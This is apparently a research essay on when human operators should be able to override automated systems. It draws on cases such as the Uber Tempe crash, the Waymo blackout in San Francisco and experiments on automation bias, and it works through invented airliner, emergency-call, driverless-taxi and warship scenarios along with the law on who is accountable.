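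Even if dispatchers obey the software, they should not rely on it alone, because it missed about 167 of the 1,110 cardiac arrests. A better rule might let either the dispatcher or the software start a full response, and let neither cancel one the other had started. This suits emergency calls because a full response is rarely dangerous in itself. The same rule would be dangerous for firing a missile, where it is safer to require both parties to agree.

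### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that its braking could not prevent it. At that point the design relied on the operator to take control.

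The operator in the Tempe crash had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes an NTSB finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Supporters of override can therefore count Tempe as a case where a human check would have helped. But the operator would have had to be watching the road all along, because 1.2 seconds is less than half the average time drivers take to resume control.

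Uber had also removed automatic protection. Its system did not use emergency braking merely to make a collision less severe, and the Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was inactive while Uber's was driving. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 18 metres per second and was about 21.6 metres from the woman. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed the car at 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached her at about 10 metres per second. The lower speed would have greatly improved her chances of surviving, though she might still have died.

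Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed recordings of their behavior. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Human override had kept someone answerable for the crash, but Uber had decided how much supervision and backup she had.

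### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how a human check can fail when many cars need it at once. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road, adding to the congestion. Fortune reports that some stopped in the middle of junctions and that Waymo suspended its service that evening.

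Queues like this can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, a car that stops has 200 others ahead of it and will wait five minutes. Staffing that is generous on an ordinary day can therefore be far too low when one problem affects the whole fleet.

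Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also suspects poor handling of the queue. He notes that some taxis were blocking others, so workers may have had to free particular cars first. He also speculates that the cars rejected the remote workers' suggestions. Smith has long argued that engineers should set a minimum standard for the safe state a vehicle falls back on, since stopping in a live traffic lane can be dangerous.

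Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. This in effect replaces thousands of human decisions about single junctions with one decision about the whole district. The change seems sensible, but the 7,000 crossings are weak evidence that human confirmation was unnecessary. Even if none ended in a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300 (the 95% upper limit, 3 ÷ 7,000). Waymo has not said how many of the crossings a person had confirmed, or how often a worker told a car to wait.

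### Experiments on people who work with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly from decision tasks. Combining people and AI usually helped when the people were better than the AI, but usually produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better.

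Two of the experiments illustrate the difference. In one on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In another on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. People who knew birds well could apparently tell when to trust the AI, while people who were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not. The override condition predicts this result because it depends on how well the person can tell the machine's errors from its correct decisions.

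Most of these experiments used AI from before 2023, and better systems make the condition harder to meet. In a trial that Goh and colleagues published in October 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases suit a language model because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen what to record. The result is weaker evidence about resuscitation, where doctors must spend much of their effort finding the relevant facts.

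People also follow AI when it is wrong. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews evidence on automation bias from several fields. In one randomised study of American clinicians, accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3. Assuming the smaller benefit, the clinicians would have done better without AI if it were biased in more than about a fifth of cases (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20). Showing explanations with the biased advice made no clear difference. In cockpit simulators, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not.

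In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after seeing advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course could therefore make an operator worse by replacing caution with misplaced confidence, though the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake, but even trained American Patriot crews accepted false classifications in 2003.

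### A right to override and the capacity to use it

Using a right to override takes information that reveals the error, enough time, the skill to do something better, and enough staff that somebody is free to act. If these conditions are independent, the share of errors a person reverses is roughly their product:

r = chance of having the information × chance of having the time × chance of having the skill × chance of being free

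If each of the four conditions holds 90% of the time, the person reverses 0.9⁴ = 66% of errors, but if each holds only 70% of the time, the person reverses just 24%. In the earlier example with the weaker machine, override did more good than harm only if the person reversed more than about 29% of errors. An organisation could therefore make a useful override harmful through several small cost cuts, none of which looks dangerous by itself.

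In *Re-thinking human–machine interaction and the governance of AI in the military domain*, Bode and Chandler (2026) argue for judging human control over a system's whole life rather than at the moment somebody approves an action. That would mean examining the decision to remove the second operator in Tempe and the contradictory manuals at Überlingen. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) similarly write that militaries using AI in targeting nominally keep a human in the loop while incentives, automation bias and opaque systems undermine that person's oversight.

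One drawback of a whole-life view is that designers, trainers, buyers and commanders who share control can each blame the others after an accident. The British duty-holder system is one way to address this, because it requires a named person to stop an activity whose risk is too high. A whole-life review also cannot reverse a particular wrong decision as it happens, so it complements an override rather than replacing it.

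Being held accountable might itself improve people's performance. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable were less likely to miss problems that the automation failed to flag and less likely to follow its wrong advice. Merely having to comply with a procedure did not give the same protection, and teams did no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had missed. This supports naming one responsible person, provided that person is able to intervene. Brandon Suarez, of the autonomous-flight company Reliable Robotics, told The Air Current that his industry is asking what information and capability people need before anyone can hold them accountable for an aircraft. Regulators could reasonably require an answer before they approve a design that depends on human override.

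### Trials that could settle the matter

A useful trial has to count both correct and wrong overrides, because counting only the correct ones would make overriding look good however often it was wrong. It also needs a comparison group in which people cannot override, or have only limited power to.

| Sector | What to compare | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Crews in a simulator who can only cancel Autoland entirely, who can also control the radio and choice of airport, or who cannot intervene | Unsafe landings, with and without inserted faults such as a blocked runway |
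| Emergency medicine | Dispatch centres where staff may ignore alerts, and centres where every alert triggers a full response | Arrests recognised, time to resuscitation and delays for other patients |
| Autonomous transport | Driverless cars at dark signals on a closed course, with and without human confirmation, and with normal and overloaded staffing | Collisions, near misses and minutes spent blocking the road |
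| Military command | Trained air-defence crews in exercises, with no veto, with a veto, and with a veto and an independent source of information | Missiles missed and friendly aircraft hit |

Machine errors should be about as rare in the trial as in service. Researchers could save time by making the machine wrong in a quarter of cases, as they did in the trauma study, but people who see frequent errors will probably check more carefully than they would at work. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, collecting 300 errors takes 30,000 decisions. Air-defence crews could together work through that many short simulated encounters, but flight crews could not fly that many full simulator sessions. An aviation trial would therefore have to accept a higher error rate and allow for its effect on how carefully crews check.

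The dispatch trial could not rely on survival as its main measure. Obeying every alert would have found 54 more arrests among 1,110, or about 5%. If each of those patients became 10 percentage points more likely to survive, overall survival would rise by only half a point. Detecting a rise from 10% to 10.5% would take nearly 60,000 arrests in each group, and a trial in Copenhagen alone would need more than a century to reach that number. Several large cities could instead measure recognition and time to resuscitation within a year or two, and estimate the lives saved from what is already known about how delay affects survival.

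Even a perfect trial of human vetoes would only count the losses, and commanders and governments would still have to decide how much weight each loss deserves. For example, they would have to decide whether a veto made the outcome safer if it saved two friendly aircraft but let one more missile hit a ship.

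## One architecture applied to four cases

Losses are harder to weigh when doing nothing also causes one. The generic architecture worked at the chemical plant because the plant could always shut down, so a missing decision was costly but safe. The four cases below, including their trust scores and response times, are invented to illustrate situations where a missing decision may not be safe.

All four cases use the plant's thresholds for data trust, which is high above 0.8 and low below 0.6. If the time margin is positive, a person decides. Otherwise the machine may act, but only in reversible steps if trust is low.

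### An airliner with conflicting airspeeds

An airliner is cruising at 37,000 feet when its three airspeed readings diverge to 270, 215 and 140 knots. No two agree, so the computers cannot reject a faulty reading by majority vote, and trust in the airspeed falls to 0.2. The instruments for nose angle and engine thrust still agree with one another, and trust in them stays at 0.95. A stall could kill everyone on board, but at this height a pilot can reverse small changes in nose angle or thrust.

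Suppose the autopilot disconnects and the aircraft would leave its safe speed range in 60 seconds if nobody steadied it. A crew that needs 40 seconds to notice, understand, decide and act has a margin of +20 seconds, so the crew decides. If the crew is startled and needs 80 seconds, the margin is −20 seconds and the computer may take reversible steps. However, the computer cannot reliably determine how long the crew will need.

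The computer can help both crews with one reversible step, holding the nose angle and thrust that kept the aircraft level before the fault. If this is safe for five minutes, even the startled crew has a margin of 300 − 80 = +220 seconds. The crew also has to know what is happening. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a handover communicate the system's state, the hazard, the current task, the system's limits, the available actions and the time left. A short message could cover most of this by reporting that all three airspeeds are unreliable and that the computer can hold level flight for about five minutes.

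Aviation already has nearly the same fallback, but relies on pilots to remember it. If unreliable airspeed readings put safe flight in doubt above 10,000 feet, crews of many Airbus airliners switch off the automation, then set pitch to 5° nose-up and thrust to climb from memory. They then level off and look up exact settings in a table.

The case also shows why an aircraft needs a separate trust score for each instrument. In Oktenli's design, the bad airspeed readings could lower a single combined score to the level that disables the motors, even though the other instruments could still keep the aircraft safely in the air.

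### An emergency call on a poor line

A man has collapsed at a railway station, and the caller's phone keeps cutting out. The call handler learns that the man is unresponsive and making a noise, but can't tell whether he is breathing normally. Software that analyses the call puts the chance of a cardiac arrest at 55%. Data trust is 0.4, because the handler and the software depend on the same broken audio.

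The time available is hard to define because the man's chances fall steadily, with no moment at which the outcome becomes fixed. Whether the margin is positive or negative therefore depends on the target someone has chosen. The American Heart Association's goal is to recognise a cardiac arrest within 90 seconds of the call connecting. If 70 seconds have passed and the handler needs another 30 to repeat the question and understand the answer, the margin is 20 − 30 = −10 seconds. With a three-minute target, it would be 110 − 30 = +80 seconds, and the handler would keep asking questions while the man received no help.

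With a negative margin and low trust, the software may take reversible steps. Sending an ambulance qualifies because a dispatcher can recall it. Chest compressions nearly qualify. In 2010, White and colleagues described 247 people in the Seattle area who received compressions on a dispatcher's instructions but were not in cardiac arrest. Five had a fracture, and none had damage to internal organs. The software can therefore send the ambulance while the handler explains compressions. If the line goes dead, the fallback is to keep the ambulance moving.

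Existing guidance reaches almost the same result without a trust score. The American Heart Association advises dispatchers to presume a cardiac arrest when someone is unresponsive and not breathing normally. The main difference under the architecture would be that the software could send the ambulance itself.

Badly chosen settings could make matters worse. *Human–AI Handovers* suggests a high probability of death as one risk threshold, but most real cardiac arrests would exceed it. Halting the system in those cases would stop the help, and returning the decision to the call handler would not improve the phone line.

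### A driverless car with nobody to ask

A driverless taxi stops at an unlit junction during a power cut. It tracks the surrounding vehicles well (trust score 0.9) but cannot tell whether the signal has lost power or is hidden behind branches (trust score 0.5). The difference matters because cross traffic with a green signal will not stop. The taxi requests confirmation from a remote worker and joins a five-minute queue.

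An ambulance then approaches from behind and will reach the taxi in 90 seconds. The worker would need 30 seconds to look at the junction, and the taxi 15 seconds to move, so the margin is 90 − (300 + 30 + 15) = −255 seconds. The 30 seconds might vary by company. US Senator Markey (2026) investigated remote assistance and found that companies' standards and qualifications for these workers vary widely.

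Because trust in the signal is low, the taxi may take only reversible steps. It can pull over to the kerb if there is room. If there isn't, it must either block the ambulance or cross without confirmation and risk a collision, which would be irreversible. Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute recommends that a system turn to a human when trust in its inputs drops, but here no human is free.

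The rules for driverless cars increasingly address this kind of case. A British proposal for guidance on the UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the driving system detect and respond to instructions to give way or move, including lights and sirens. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a duty to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also send an electronic message to clear an area. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the company must then direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. That is useful around a fire but too slow for an ambulance 90 seconds away, so the taxi still needs a fallback that works without a call or a message.

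### An aircraft that may be hostile

A warship in a busy strait detects an aircraft 40 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres per second. The aircraft is transmitting a civilian code but is away from the usual air route and does not answer the radio. One sensor reports radar signals typical of a fighter. Data trust is 0.4.

To protect the ship, the crew would have to fire before the aircraft came within 10 kilometres, which gives them 30,000 ÷ 250 = 120 seconds. If they need 80 seconds, the margin is +40 seconds and the commander decides. If the ship had first detected the aircraft at 25 kilometres, the margin would have been 60 − 80 = −20 seconds. The machine could then take reversible steps, such as repeating the radio warnings, turning the ship and preparing decoys. These steps may produce better evidence, but they do not determine what to do if the aircraft reaches 10 kilometres still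 unidentified.

Military rules also leave that judgement to the commander. Even under "weapons tight", the ship may fire in self-defence, so the commander has to judge whether it is under attack. The law of war requires those who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Feasibility depends partly on the time available, so the law allows for a short margin without specifying its length. Under the conditions in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, the ship would hold fire if the commander did not answer.

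### What happens if nobody decides

Oktenli's rule of aborting when authorisation does not arrive would have very different effects in the four cases.

| Case | Authority state | Effect of aborting | More suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting airspeeds | Machine takes reversible steps until the crew is ready | The aircraft keeps flying with nobody steadying it | Hold nose angle and thrust |
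| Poor emergency line | Machine may send an ambulance, and the handler may start compressions | The patient goes without help | Treat the call as a cardiac arrest until somebody rules it out |
| Unlit junction | Machine may take only reversible steps | The car may block an ambulance | Leave the traffic lane, then stop |
| Unidentified aircraft | Commander decides if there is time; otherwise machine may take only reversible steps | The ship may be hit | None is safe, so the commander has to choose beforehand |

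Stopping is usually the safest thing a car can do, but it can hurt people outside the car. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected part of San Francisco during the blackout of December 2025. Between noon and 11 pm, they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that were classified as needing outside help to proceed. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops. Some stops had causes other than unlit signals, such as congestion.

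SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, instead reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. It probably counted stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were there. Its count of at least 63 cars retrieved by hand also matches the remaining 4% of Waymo's stops. SFCTA says at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

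A stopped car can also get in the way when there is no blackout. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). A police officer spoke to the company through the car's speaker, and the car took at least a minute to drive away. NHTSA has identified a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, and in its letter to developers it rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

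Smith says that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 of SAE's driving-automation scale, which relies on a person as the fallback. Companies describe their driverless taxis as level 4, which needs no human fallback. He also points out that if a power cut took down wireless communications, the cars could receive no remote help, however many workers were on duty.

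Individual cars' decisions can also add up to a problem that no single car can detect. In San Francisco, requests for help rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about unlit signals. A shared architecture would need a similar check across the whole fleet, because a car cannot tell from its view of a junction how many other cars are waiting.

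At sea, both possible defaults, holding fire and firing, have killed people. In May 1987 the American frigate *Stark* did not fire at an Iraqi aircraft in the Persian Gulf, and two missiles from the aircraft killed 37 sailors. In July 1988, also in the Gulf, the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. If only these deaths counted, and firing would always have saved the sailors, holding fire would be better unless the chance that the aircraft was hostile exceeded 290 ÷ (290 + 37) = 89%. This calculation leaves out the loss of the ship and the legal protection of civilians. It also requires a probability that the crew in the constructed case could not estimate reliably.

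Supporters of a shared architecture can reply that the fallback is just another setting. They could improve the architecture by scoring inaction like any other action. Waiting on the emergency call would then count as severe and irreversible, and aborting would no longer look like the cautious choice. Supporters of sector rules can answer that the fallback determines who is in danger when everything else has failed, so letting each sector set it concedes much of their case. They are right about the emergency call and the warship, where choosing the fallback is most of the decision.

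### Pilots, clinicians and hospitals

The law also differs on who is accountable for the result. In the United States, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft. Blanks, Cook and colleagues explain in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control* that only this pilot may depart from the rules in an emergency that requires immediate action, and that the pilot must explain the decision afterwards. The airline controls how flights start, proceed and end, but it does not have this emergency power in flight.

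Software also has no authority of its own to leave the altitude that air traffic control has assigned, yet a computer that held nose angle and thrust could drift away from it. Blanks and colleagues suggest that an airline could define such contingency actions in advance and have the regulator approve them as procedures. The airline would then use its authority before the emergency, and the captain would keep authority during the flight. On international flights, the Montreal Convention also makes the airline pay passengers' proven damages for injury or death up to a fixed limit, even if nobody was at fault.

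English courts judge clinicians by whether a responsible body of fellow professionals would have acted the same way, provided the practice withstands logical scrutiny. The employer normally pays if an employee was negligent. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that an ambulance service owed a patient a duty of care once it had accepted the emergency call. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), the Supreme Court found a hospital trust liable after a receptionist gave a man with a head injury misleading information about the waiting time. The duty can therefore cover staff with no clinical training.

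Neither judgment concerned AI. An ambulance service would probably still owe the man at the station a duty of care if its software had dismissed the call, but a court would have to decide what a reasonable handler would do with a 55% alert. Patients in the European Union may also have a claim against the software's maker. A new directive applies strict product liability to software, so a claimant must prove a defect but not negligence. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

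### The user-in-charge and the company

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves much of the responsibility for driving away from the user-in-charge. This person is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, but not for matters such as being unfit to drive. If the vehicle demands that the user take over, the immunity lasts until the end of the transition period. It can continue after that if the vehicle fails to deal safely with a user who has not responded.

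The Act also covers a handover that comes too late. If the vehicle gives up control one second before a collision that its own driving has caused, the user commits no driving offence by failing to prevent it, provided they drove in that second as well as anyone could expect of a careful and competent driver. This protects a user whose time margin is negative, without anyone having to calculate the margin.

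In *Human–AI Handovers*, by contrast, a designated human remains ultimately responsible even while the AI leads, and a monitor who misses a detectable warning is responsible for that lapse. A British car could use the framework's authority states, but not its rules on responsibility.

The taxi at the junction has no user-in-charge. The "authorised self-driving entity" is generally responsible for keeping the vehicle driving safely and legally, and the licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. One company may fill both roles. If two companies split them, the operator would probably be accountable for having too few remote workers, and the self-driving entity for a car that requested help too often.

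The government can order a company to compensate road users if the company's breach of regulatory requirements caused them loss, damage or "inconvenience or annoyance". Senior managers who consent to withholding required safety information commit an offence themselves, with a maximum sentence of five years. Under the Act, a vehicle is not travelling autonomously while somebody monitors it with a view to intervening immediately, so a company could not keep a remote worker constantly ready to brake and still describe the car as driving itself.

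American law is less settled. NHTSA points out that human drivers who impede first responders can be fined or even jailed, but a car cannot. Covington explains that since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead.

### The commander, and the people at risk

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable measures. If the ship's officers honestly mistake an airliner for an attacker after taking every feasible precaution, there may be no crime for the commander or anyone else to answer for. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but its own law recognises command responsibility.

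The state may still pay compensation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed by the *Vincennes*, without admitting legal liability.

| Case | Who answers first | Organisation behind them | Who bears the risk | Did they agree to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting airspeeds | Pilot in command | Airline | Everyone on board, including the pilot | They chose to fly, but had no say in the fallback |
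| Poor emergency line | Call handler, and later the treating clinician | Ambulance service, and later the hospital | The patient | No, because the patient is unconscious |
| Unlit junction | No individual in the car | Self-driving company and licensed operator | The passenger, other road users and the ambulance's patient | Only the passenger |
| Unidentified aircraft | Commander | The state | The ship's crew and the people in the aircraft | The crew accepted military risks; civilians in the aircraft did not |

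The people who decide also share the risk to different degrees. An airline captain will probably die if the aircraft crashes, while a remote worker is safe even if the taxi crashes. The ship's commander is in danger if the crew hold fire, but not if they shoot down an airliner by mistake. An authority rule should account for this imbalance, because even a conscientious commander may see more danger in waiting.

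### Where the architecture fits

The table separates the fallback from the authority state, because they often fit differently. "Settings" means that the part fits with sector-specific settings.

| Part | Airliner | Emergency call | Driverless car | Air defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Settings: each instrument needs its own score | Does not fit: a score can rate the line, but not whether the caller is right | Settings: developers must test the score at unlit and hidden signals | Does not fit: an enemy can supply false data that score well |
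| Time margin | Settings: it needs response times from startled crews | Settings: the service has to choose a deadline | Settings: it must include the queue for remote help | Settings: it depends on the range and speed of the enemy's weapons |
| Severity and reversibility | Settings: a change that is reversible at 37,000 feet may not be near the ground | Fits: a dispatcher can recall an ambulance, but nobody can reverse a death | Settings: the harm from stopping depends on who is behind | Does not fit: no agreed scale weighs a ship's crew against civilians |
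| Authority state | Fits: the machine steadies the aircraft until the crew can decide | Settings: either party may start help, but neither may cancel the other's | Settings: it needs a state for when no person is available | Fits: weapons control orders already work this way |
| Aborting as the fallback | Does not fit: an aircraft cannot stop in the air | Does not fit: the patient may die without help | Settings: the car should leave the traffic lane first | Does not fit: holding fire may lose the ship |
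| Record | Fits: airliners already carry flight recorders | Settings: confidentiality limits who may see it | Fits: the new UN rules already require recorded safety data | Settings: secrecy may keep it from victims and courts |
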